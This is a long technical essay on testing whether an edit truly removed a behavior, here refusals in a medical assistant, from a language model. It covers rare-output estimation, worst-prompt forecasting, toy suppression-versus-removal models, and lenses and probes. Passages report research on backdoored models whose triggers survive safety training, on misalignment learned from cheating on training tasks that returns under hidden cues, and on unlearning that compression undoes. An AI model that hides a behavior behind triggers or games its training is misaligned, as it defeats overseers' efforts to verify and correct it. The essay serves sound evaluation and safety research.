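All these figures depend on the decoding settings. Many systems use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. On TOFU, leakage barely grew with the number of samples when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1, but it did grow when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that once a model has produced the first sensitive token, the rest of the answer often follows with high probability. A decoder that excludes that token can therefore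 hide the whole answer.

As part of a remedy, Scholten and colleagues propose a decoder that sets the temperature to zero whenever the model's confidence in its answer is high. This lowers the risk for ordinary users, but anyone with the weights can choose other settings. To support a claim about the weights, the developer should sample at temperature 1 with no tokens excluded, as well as with the settings patients will use.

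### Probabilities too small to sample

If a behavior is much rarer than 1 in n, a set of n samples will almost always contain none of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) points out that the result then looks the same whether the true rate is 10^−10 or 10^−20. The model's token probabilities don't have this limit. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes how to get the probability of a whole passage by running the model once on the prompt and passage together. As with refusal phrases, multiplying the token probabilities gives the exact probability of the passage, however small it is. Interpreting that probability is harder because it shrinks with every added token. A 50-token passage with a probability of 10^−21 has a geometric mean probability of about 0.38 per token, which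 is quite high for natural text.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each passage with similar text that the model can't have memorized. The researchers took books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and matched each with a newer book by the same author, published after training ended. They set the threshold for each old book at the probability of the most probable 50-token passage in the new one, leaving out quotations from older works. The thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21.

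By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but passages that would almost certainly appear within 100,000 tries made up only 12.3% of the book. Producing a passage at the 10^−21 threshold would take about 3 × 10^21 tries, which at a thousand tries per second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. A passage can therefore be far too improbable ever to appear, yet much more probable than if the model had not been trained on it. A developer could not truthfully claim that the model has lost such a passage, even though users will never see it.

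The comparison also guards against mistaking predictable wording for memorization. OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of 10-token passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 1.84% of those from articles written after its training cutoff. The matches from the later articles must come from predictable wording. Standard refusal phrases are about as short, so a moderate probability for "I'm sorry, but I can't" may reflect ordinary English as well as leftover refusal training.

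The probability of an exact text covers only that wording, so it can understate how often a model produces nearly the same text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. Given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 0.1431 probability of continuing with the exact text. Adding two nearly identical continuations brought the total to 0.3579, and a wider search through the most probable continuations brought it to at least 0.716. The decoder allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which gave the exact wording of some passages a probability of zero. Near-copies of those passages, which could differ by as little as a space after a dash, had a total probability of more than 0.85.

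Sampling counts the behavior however it is worded, but the researchers estimate that measuring a rate of 0.001 reliably takes about 100,000 samples per passage. Their search takes about as much compute as 20 samples and gives a lower bound on the rate.

Refusals vary far more in wording, and the probability of one fixed refusal is likewise only a lower bound on the total refusal rate. Adding the probabilities of other refusals raises this bound but never gives an upper bound.

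### Estimating rare answers with fewer samples

Several methods from 2026 combine the breadth of sampling with the reach of exact probabilities. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that shows the behavior more often and then corrects for the difference. With k answers, the estimate is:

estimated rate = (1/k) × the sum, over all answers, of h × P(answer under the tested model) / P(answer under the second model)

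Here h is 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. An answer that shows the behavior but is 1,000 times as probable under the second model as under the tested one counts as a thousandth of a hit. The researchers estimated rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for similar accuracy. They checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples. This check is weakest for the rarest behaviors, because a behavior with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would appear only about once in those samples.

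The developer of the medical assistant could sample refusals from the original model, which refuses often, and weight them by their probability under the edited model. This would test for refusals in the old style with little compute. But if the edit had led the model to refuse in new words, the original model would almost never write those refusals, so a few hundred samples would probably contain none and the estimated refusal rate would be far too low.

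Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the second model in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They start many answers at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by the model's internal activations. They copy answers in sparsely filled groups and drop some from crowded ones, so more computation goes to unusual answers. Each answer has a weight, and copying or dropping answers doesn't change a group's total weight. This keeps the final estimate unbiased however the researchers form the groups.

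They tested the method on a small story-writing model that produced toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples, plain sampling would have an 84% chance of finding no toxic text. The best versions of the new method averaged 1.25 and 1.29 in 100,000 over 40 runs, but single runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. The gain was about the same as doubling the number of plain samples, and the method did worse than plain sampling when the groups were formed poorly.

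The samples also remain valid if the definition of the behavior changes, which is a more useful advantage for judging removal. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxic text after sampling, their estimates stayed within about 15% of the reference figures. Two methods that rely on a second distribution, including one by Angell and colleagues, gave estimates that were up to about 60% too low. A developer who decides late that deflections count as refusals would face the same problem.

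These methods estimate rare answers to a fixed prompt, whereas Wu and Hilton study rare prompts. They estimate how often a random prompt makes a model output a particular token, when the model always chooses the most probable one. They worked with rates between 10^−9 and 10^−5, allowed each method 65,536 model runs and checked the estimates against more than four billion runs. Searching for prompts that trigger the token gave the best estimates. They also tried fitting a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extrapolating from it, which can work even if the search finds no triggering prompt.

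*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that for the rarest tokens, the prompt search often finds nothing and estimates their probability as exactly zero. The paper's alternative starts with typical activations and moves in stages toward those that would produce the token. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six stages, for example, the estimated rate is one in a million. This method often beat the older extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Someone checking a removal claim should probably prefer overestimates, since an estimate that is too low makes a failed edit look successful.

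Both studies used models with at most four layers, and Wu and Hilton's prompts were random strings of tokens, so neither study shows that the methods work on a full-sized assistant. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses a more practical case, estimating how often prompts trigger a behavior when the weights are unavailable, as they often will be to an outside auditor.

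### Forecasting the worst prompt

The developer can test perhaps a thousand questions, but patients will ask millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the tested prompts to predict how the worst prompt in a much larger set will behave. The method starts with each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer to that prompt shows the behavior. This probability can be 0.001 even if none of the answers sampled so far has shown the behavior.

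The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each one to a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as 1 in 100,000, and convert the score there back into a probability.

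The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises.

In an invented example with 1,000 medical questions, suppose the tenth-highest refusal probability is 10^−6 and the highest is 10^−4. The top 1% of questions thus begins at 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at 10^−4. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 has cut −log p by a factor of 1.5, and on a straight line each further tenfold step does the same:

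| Share of questions | Refusal probability reached | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |

None of the tested questions would be likely to show a refusal in 1,000 samples. Among 100,000 questions, however, the developer should expect one that the model refuses about 1.7% of the time. The many questions with lower refusal probabilities add to the total risk. If the model responds to each question once, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) over all the questions, where p is the probability that the model refuses a given question.

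Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on prompts that asked Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to predict the highest among 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

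Most of these tests used the exact probability of one fixed harmful answer because it required little computation. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and counted those containing the relevant keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, and 75% of the time they correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

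Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed answer with their importance sampling estimates. They used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%, and the predictions matched it well. But they split the set at random, so both parts probably contained rewordings of the same requests, which would make the task easier than predicting the risk for new requests.

Because the line depends on only ten prompts, one unusual prompt can shift the whole forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts more dependable by training AI agents so that their worst risks are easier to predict.

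### The prompts behind every estimate

Every figure in this section applies only to prompts like the ones tested. Scholten and colleagues bound the leak rate for fixed prompts. Jones and colleagues assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and warn that users may change what they ask as they learn how a model behaves. If a hidden trigger phrase brings the refusals back but no test prompt contains it, more samples or a better forecast won't reveal that.

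Even ordinary rewording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the tested models. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. For another request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 0.15%. A bound based on thousands of samples of one wording would not have covered users who phrased the request differently.

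Drawing test questions from real use solves part of this problem, but it can hide a high refusal rate in a small group. If 1% of a hospital's questions were in Zulu, and the model refused 2% of those (as GPT-4o did in HealMed) and none of the others, its overall refusal rate would be 0.02%. A random sample of 1,000 questions would contain no refusals 82% of the time, whereas 1,000 questions in Zulu would contain about 20 refusals.

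## Why a clean output does not settle what remains inside

Suppose the developer of the medical assistant has read the probabilities correctly, and a large sample of full answers contains hardly any refusals. The developer concludes that the assistant has lost its disposition to refuse harmless medical questions. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. On the tested prompts, the refusal tokens have almost no probability.
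2. The assistant has no other way to refuse, so it almost never refuses those prompts.
3. The tested prompts resemble the ones patients will send, so it will almost never refuse patients either.
4. An assistant that almost never refuses no longer contains the machinery that made it refuse.

The developer can measure step 1 directly. Step 2 fails if the refusals now begin "That is a question for your doctor", which the developer can discover by reading full answers. Step 3 fails if the assistant still refuses in a language or format the developer never tried. Step 4 can fail even when the other three hold, and more output testing won't reveal the failure.

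### Two edits with the same output

A toy model with one internal feature shows how step 4 fails. The feature, r, is 1 when a question is medical and 0 otherwise, and it determines how likely the model is to refuse:

refusal log-odds = −3 + 6r

The original model's log-odds of refusing are 3 on medical questions and −3 on all other questions. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−x), so the model refuses medical questions with probability 0.95 and other questions with probability 0.05.

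Edit A leaves r alone and adds a term in a late layer that cancels its effect:

−3 + 6r − 6r = −3

Edit B changes the weights that compute r, so that r is 0 for every question:

−3 + 6 × 0 = −3

Both edited models refuse every question with probability 0.05, so no set of prompts could tell them apart. Tests that look inside the models or alter them could:

| | Original model | After edit A | After edit B |
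|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal probability on medical questions | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Can a linear probe read r? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refusal probability if the weight on r rises from 6 to 7 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Refusal probability of the original model after a patch with this model's r | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The third row simulates a small amount of further training. After edit A, raising one weight from 6 to 7 more than doubles the refusal probability, and raising the weight to 9 brings the probability to 0.5. After edit B, the same weight multiplies zero, so changing it has no effect. To restore refusals, training would have to rebuild r or raise the constant −3, and a higher constant would make the model refuse cooking questions too.

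In the last row, the developer copies r from the edited model into the original model while both process the same medical question. Edit A's r is still 1, so the original model refuses as before, but Edit B's r is 0, so the original model no longer refuses.

If the developer copies in the other direction, putting the original model's r into the model with edit B, the edited model's refusal probability rises to 0.95, because the weight of 6 that turns r into a refusal is still there. Even edit B is not a complete removal, because it destroyed the signal but not the model's response to it.

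Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, describe the same contrast in language models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Two edited models can score equally on the forgotten questions, although one has lost the circuit that produced the answers (a set of connected components) and the other has kept it. In the second model, a later layer diverts the circuit's output to a refusal. To tell the two apart, the researchers estimate how much each connection in the circuit contributes to the answer before and after the edit:

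divergence = sum of |original contribution − edited contribution| / sum of |original contribution|

In the toy model, the connection from r contributes 6 on a medical question. It still contributes 6 after edit A, so the divergence is 0, and it contributes nothing after edit B, so the divergence is 1. In a real model, widespread damage can also cause a high divergence, so Sadhu and colleagues combine it with a second measure of how far the change extends beyond the circuit.

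Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, prove that no score computed from outputs can rule out a case like edit A. They take any edited model and add the original model's internal features to one of its layers, with weights of zero between those features and the output. The enlarged model gives the same output as the edited model on every input, so it gets the same score on every output test. But a probe can read anything from the enlarged model that it could read from the original. The proof shows that such models are possible, not that ordinary training produces them.

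If a developer deletes the output unit for one class in an image classifier, the classifier can no longer output that class, but its earlier layers are unchanged. Similarly, giving "Sorry" a hugely negative logit would stop a language model from producing that token without changing the model's earlier layers.

In a real assistant, a successful probe for r would not prove that the edit failed. The assistant has to recognize medical questions to answer them well, so a probe could probably detect them even in a model that never learned to refuse. Similarly, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a probe on an image classifier can often pick out a class the model was never trained on, because that class resembles others in the training data. They therefore compare the edited model's probe scores with those of several reference models, not with zero.

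### Refusals outside the tested prompts

Both toy edits apply to every question, but a developer trains the assistant on a limited set of prompts. Suppose t is 1 for prompts that resemble that set and 0 for all others, and the late term works only when t is 1:

refusal log-odds = −3 + 6r − 6rt

After the edit, medical questions that resemble the training prompts have a refusal probability of 0.05, while all other medical questions have a probability of 0.95, the same as before. If these other questions make up 1% of what patients ask, the average refusal rate is 5.9%, compared with 5% if the edit had worked on every medical question. A random sample of 1,000 questions could easily miss that difference.

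Researchers have built language models that behave this way. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to act maliciously when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The behavior could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, all of which might have been expected to remove it. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the trigger on purpose, so their results don't show whether ordinary training would create one.

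In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a behavior can remain in a model even when its answers to ordinary questions look clean. It was already known that a model trained to write insecure code can also start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. They tried several ways of preventing or undoing this in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly. They asked the same questions again with a cue from the training data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

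| Model and training | Harmful or otherwise misaligned answers, standard prompts | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 benign conversations | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

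Only the first row concerns an attempt to remove behavior that a model already had, and the effect it reports is small. A rate of 0.41% is about 10 answers in 2,400, though GPT-4o without any of this training gave none. The other rows show that training can unintentionally link a behavior to a cue, but not how often a removal attempt leaves such a link.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose work Dubiński and colleagues discuss, provide more direct evidence. They gave safety training to models that had become misaligned more broadly after learning to cheat on training tasks. The misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

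The cues can be hard to guess. After training on a mixture in which only the fish recipes contained poison, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. An outside auditor would have little reason to mention fish. The assistant's developer can do better by writing test questions that copy the format and wording of the examples that originally taught the model to refuse.

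### Why absence is harder to show than presence

A thousand helpful answers to harmless medical questions don't prove that the assistant can no longer refuse one, though a single refusal would prove that it still can. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software when he said that testing can reveal bugs but never show that there are none. An essay on that remark, *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, points out that testing does prove a function correct if it has a finite set of inputs and all of them are tested.

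Testing every possible prompt is impractical for a language model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10^51 possible prompts of just ten tokens. Even testing them all would not settle what remains inside, because removal is a claim about the weights that produce the outputs, whereas a program's correctness depends only on the outputs themselves.

Bayes' rule makes the asymmetry precise. It says how a test result should change the odds between two explanations:

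new odds = old odds × (probability of the result under edit A / probability of the result under edit B)

In the toy model, each output has the same probability under edit A as under edit B, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. A developer who thought suppression and removal were equally likely before testing should still think so after a million answers. But those answers are excellent evidence against the possibility that the edit did nothing. Answering ten medical questions in a row without a refusal is trillions of times more likely under either edit than under the original model.

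The edit that works only when t is 1 falls between these extremes. Clean answers are evidence against it only to the extent that the test was likely to include prompts where t is 0. Fifty questions in an unfamiliar format may therefore add much more evidence than another thousand in the usual style, which would add almost none.

A refusal doesn't prove that the old mechanism survived, either. The toy model with edit B refuses 5% of medical questions, but it also refuses 5% of cooking questions, so its refusals don't depend on r. A refusal rate higher than a reference model's on the same questions would be evidence that the mechanism survived.

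### Forgetting in image classifiers

*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compared the outputs and internals of edited models with those of reference models. All its experiments used image classifiers, not language models.

They begin with a short proof that matching outputs don't imply matching internals. A classifier's last step multiplies an internal vector h by a matrix W to get one score for each class. If the vector has more entries than there are classes, some nonzero vector z satisfies Wz = 0. An edit can then add z to the internal vector of every forgotten image without affecting any score:

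W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh

This construction would usually fail at the last layer of a large language model. The vocabulary has more tokens than the vector has entries, so W generally doesn't send any nonzero z to zero. This limit doesn't affect edit A, because edit A cancels a feature from an earlier layer.

In the main experiment, the researchers applied seven unlearning methods to a classifier with ten classes to make it forget one of them, airplanes. They also trained ten reference models without any airplane pictures. To probe each model, they froze its internal layers and trained a new final layer on the original labels, including "airplane". In a separate relearning test, they trained the models on five airplane pictures until they recognized at least 90% of new ones. The table gives four of the seven methods:

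| Model | Airplanes recognized at the output | Airplanes recognized by the probe | Training passes to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.7% | 98.2% | — |
| Reference models | 0% | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | Never (3 runs) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |

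The probe and the relearning test both suggest that SSD and POUR-D left knowledge of airplanes in the model. Models treated with either method stopped naming airplanes, but the probe recognized airplanes far more often in them than in a reference model, and they relearned airplanes sooner. For the other two methods, the tests disagree. The Amnesiac model had a high probe score but never relearned airplanes in the time allowed. The SCRUB model matched the reference model under the probe and relearned airplanes fastest, but by the time it did, it no longer recognized any other class, so its speed is weak evidence that knowledge of airplanes had survived.

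Yong and colleagues also measured how similar each edited model's internal vectors were to those of the reference models. The models edited by all seven methods fell outside the range of variation among the reference models, but such a difference can come from damage as well as from leftover knowledge. They also treat the comparison as one-sided. It can show that an edited model differs from a retrained one, but a model inside the range may still differ in ways it doesn't detect.

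The outputs match exactly in the proof, but in these experiments the edited models matched the reference models' accuracy on airplanes while their outputs differed in other ways. A test that uses outputs to judge whether images were in the training data gave 26.3% for a reference model, 4.2% for Amnesiac and 40.2% for SCRUB. Examining the outputs more closely would therefore have exposed some of the mismatch. The results are strong evidence against relying on accuracy alone, but weaker evidence about models whose whole output distributions match.

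### When the difference inside matters

If two models respond identically to every input, the difference between them may not matter, because patients see only the answers. It's reasonable to say that edit A removed the disposition to refuse medical questions, since no question triggers a refusal any more. Edit A may also be the better edit, because edit B destroys a feature that the assistant could use to give good medical answers. Yong and colleagues accept that output tests remain useful when outsiders can see only a model's outputs.

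But "every input" assumes that the weights stay the same. The conditions that trigger a disposition can include a change to the model as well as a new prompt. After edit A, the toy model will not refuse a medical question, but it will if someone slightly weakens the late term, much as the wrapped glass can break once someone takes off the packing.

Lee, Foote and colleagues tested this with small language models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one model on English and Korean text, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's next-token distributions on both languages, until the difference was close to zero. As a control, they trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same distributions.

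All three models now produced nearly the same output. When the researchers trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same happened when the removed skill was multiplication and division. Since the control had copied the same outputs, the advantage must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. The effect may differ in size for the medical assistant, because the language models had only 100 million parameters and a whole language is much more to remove than a habit of refusing.

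Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw an even faster return in image classifiers with a planted trigger. Their edit cut the trigger's success rate to 1.5–7.8%, depending on the trigger type. When they edited only the last layer, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 triggered images brought the rate back to 76–100%. A classifier that had never contained the trigger stayed at 1–2% after the same step.

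Compression can undo an edit without any training. To save memory, developers often round each weight to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits to store. Sadhu and colleagues found that the smallest gap between those values was 47 to 828 times larger than the changes that the unlearning methods they tested made to individual weights, so most edited weights round to the same values as the originals. The compressed model regained at most about seven percentage points of accuracy on their multiple-choice questions, but the effect can be much larger when the model is asked to recite text.

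Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, measured how closely models reproduced passages from the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.7 | 94.0 |
| Reference model | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| SimNPO | 0 | 71.3 |
| NPO with a penalty for changes on the retain set | 0 | 49.2 |
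| NPO | 0 | 4.7 |
| MASC (the researchers' own method) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Most of the text came back when the SimNPO model was compressed, even though it had scored a seemingly perfect 0 beforehand. That score was already suspicious, because a model that had never seen the passages scored 14.5. But MASC also scored far below this reference model, and compression didn't reverse its effect. This doesn't prove that MASC removed the text, because an edit that only suppresses text could survive the rounding used in compression if its weight changes were large enough.

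New contexts are a separate problem for the objection, because in practice a developer knows only that the two models behave alike on the tested prompts. An edit that works only when t is 1 would produce the same result on those prompts.

Edits A and B are equally good for a hospital that keeps the weights fixed and tests the assistant on representative questions, and a thorough output test is the right one to run. The hospital should test the compressed version if patients will use that version, and repeat the test whenever the developer supplies new weights.

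## Reading the model's internal state with lenses and linear probes

A company that publishes the medical assistant's weights needs evidence about both the model's answers and what the edit left inside the model. The easiest way to examine what is left inside is to record the residual stream while the edited model processes questions that the original model refused. Lenses turn the recorded vectors into token probabilities, and linear probes use the vectors to predict properties that the developer has labeled. Both methods only read the vectors, so finding information this way doesn't show that the model still uses it.

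### Token probabilities from earlier layers

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to the vector at an earlier layer instead of the last one:

probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W × norm(h(ℓ)))

Here W is the output matrix, h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, and norm is the rescaling that the model always applies before the output matrix. The writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out that the results are readable because vectors from the middle of a model already resemble next-token distributions when decoded this way.

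Some invented readings show what the developer would look for. The table gives the total probability of the refusal tokens at the start of the answer to a harmless medical question:

| Layer | Original model | After an edit that suppresses | After an edit that removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 32 (output) | 0.70 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

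The two edits are indistinguishable at the output. But after the suppressing edit, the refusal tokens still become likely by layer 24, and the last layers then lower their probability.

The logit lens can misread early layers, because the output matrix fits the form that information takes at the last layer. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first converts each layer's vector into that form:

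probabilities at layer ℓ = softmax(W × norm(A(ℓ) × h(ℓ) + b(ℓ)))

Researchers train a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer to bring the probabilities read from that layer as close as possible to the model's final ones. This makes the readings better calibrated. Epifantsev and colleagues used a lens trained this way to follow the refusal token through the layers of Llama and Qwen.

If refusal tokens are always improbable at the edited model's output, a lens trained on that model may learn to filter out the signal the developer is looking for. A lens trained on the original model avoids this, but its conversions may not fit the layers that the edit changed. It is probably best to try both, along with the plain logit lens, and to investigate any differences in their results.

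Lenses can expose some kinds of suppression. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which lens readings contained facts that a model had been instructed not to reveal. But a lens gives only token probabilities. An early layer might encode that a question calls for a refusal in a form that later layers turn into "Sorry", and applying the output matrix directly to the early layer wouldn't necessarily produce that word.

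### Training a linear probe

A developer can train a linear probe to detect any property, whether or not it corresponds to a token. This requires a set of labeled questions. For refusal, the labels should come from the original model, with 1 for each question it refused and 0 for each it answered. The edited model's responses are unsuitable because nearly all of them would have the same label.

When the removed behavior is knowledge of certain facts, the labels have to mark answers as right or wrong instead. *LUMOS* (2026) pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, taking the incorrect one from the model's own mistakes where possible. The probe then has to identify the correct answer from the internal vector.

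The developer also has to choose a token position. The last token of the prompt is a natural choice for refusal, since the model has processed the whole question by then and is about to start its answer. *LUMOS* applies its probe to the last token of the proposed answer.

For a vector h, the probe calculates the probability that the label is 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The expression w·h means multiplying each entry of h by the matching weight in w and adding up the results. If h is (1.5, 0.5), w is (2, −1) and b is −0.5, then w·h + b is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the predicted probability of a refusal is 0.88. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

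Training adjusts w and b while the language model's weights stay fixed. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) gives a common form of the quantity to minimize:

loss = −(average log-probability of the correct label) + α × (sum of the squared weights in w)

The second term discourages large weights. Without a limit like this, a probe on a 4,096-entry vector could fit 1,000 training questions perfectly even if the labels were random. Accuracy on the training questions therefore means very little, and the developer needs to test the probe on separate questions.

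Related questions must all go into the same set. If "What kills head lice?" is in the training set and "How do I kill head lice?" is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognizing the topic of lice. Fedzechkina and colleagues, who probed models that answer questions about pictures, put all the questions about a picture and all its distorted copies into the same set.

The developer uses a third set, the development set, to choose the layer and the value of α. *LUMOS* trains one probe per layer, picks the layer that does best on the development set and reports only that layer's result on the test set. Picking the best layer on the test set would inflate the score. If 29 probes guessed independently on 200 test questions with equal numbers of each label, the best one would score about 57% on average. Probes at neighboring layers tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation is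 usually smaller, but it can be as large as the effect the developer hopes to measure.

### What a probe's score has to beat

A probe can be right 89% of the time and show little about the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes a probe on 549 factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed to answer correctly. The model refused 147 of them and gave a wrong answer to the other 402. The probe read the last token of the prompt and predicted which of the two would happen:

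| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always predict a wrong answer | 73.2% |
| Classifier that sees only the words of the question | 82.0% |
| Linear probe on the internal vector | 89.4% |

The words of the question account for more than half of the probe's advantage over constant guessing. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the model's training data ended, and most such questions named a year, so a classifier without access to the model could guess when a refusal was likely. Only the remaining 7.4 percentage points are evidence of something the model itself computed. The advantage was 9.6 points among the questions about later events, so it didn't come only from distinguishing earlier events from later ones.

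Another probe, which predicted whether Qwen would answer correctly, did less well in the same comparison. It scored 82.4%, while a classifier that used features of the question, including its expected difficulty, scored 80.0%.

The medical assistant has the same problem with words such as "kill". If the original model refused most questions containing that word, a probe on the edited model could predict those refusals just by detecting the word, even if the edit had completely removed the refusal behavior.

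A classifier trained on the words alone is thus the first comparison to make. The developer should then repeat the whole procedure, with the same questions and labels, on two other models. The original model's score gives the level to expect if the edit changed nothing inside, and the reference model's score gives the level to expect from a model that never learned the behavior. The edited model's position between the two is easy to express:

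share remaining = (edited − reference) / (original − reference)

If the probe's accuracy were 95% on the original model, 80% on the reference model and 83% on the edited model, the share would be 20%. This number describes only the probe's accuracy and wouldn't mean that a fifth of the mechanism had survived.

A true reference model for refusal is hard to obtain. The best substitute may be the model before assistant training, but it is imperfect because that training changes much more than refusals, and because ordinary text also contains refusals.

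The developer should also train the probe on shuffled labels, which are unrelated to the questions. Accuracy on new questions should then fall to about the level of always guessing the same label. If it stays higher, the procedure has a fault, such as using the test set to choose the layer. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, this control showed that a margin of about one percentage point is too small to count as evidence.

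The developer can also check a last-layer probe by passing its weights through the model's output matrix, which shows the tokens that the probe's direction favors. In the Qwen study, the top ten were all variants of "as" and the next was "there", the words that usually open this model's refusals. The probe was largely reading the token that the model was about to write. On an edited model, such a probe would mostly duplicate the refusal log-odds. The Qwen probes did nearly as well from layer 16 onward, so the developer can look for the signal well before the output.

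### Probes of models trained to forget

In one of the early tests of this kind on a language model, Lynch and colleagues studied a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The model's familiarity with the books had dropped by 77% on those researchers' own measure, which scored how well it continued Harry Potter passages. Lynch and colleagues then trained probes to pick the correct answer to two-option trivia questions. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate for the edited model as for the original.

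This shows that the knowledge was still readable inside the model, but a better output test would also have found it. In its written answers, the edited model did nearly as well as the original at choosing between the two options, and it did better than the original on short-answer trivia. The edit had mainly stopped the model from writing passages in the style of the books, and the original measure rewarded that change.

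To find out what each measurement adds, a study needs to apply several to the same edited models. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) did this in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, testing eight unlearning methods on the biosecurity questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They scored each model's written answer and the most probable of the four option letters, and for some models they also trained probes on every layer.

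Before any edit, Zephyr-7B answered 66.5% of the four-option multiple-choice questions correctly; guessing would score 25%. Editing it with either of two methods, RMU or ELM, lowered its score to about 30%, but for different reasons. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers were one of the four letters, and about 40% of those were correct. The researchers scored all its other answers at the guessing rate, so its total score was 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25% = 31%. The ELM model gave a valid letter 90% of the time but was usually wrong.

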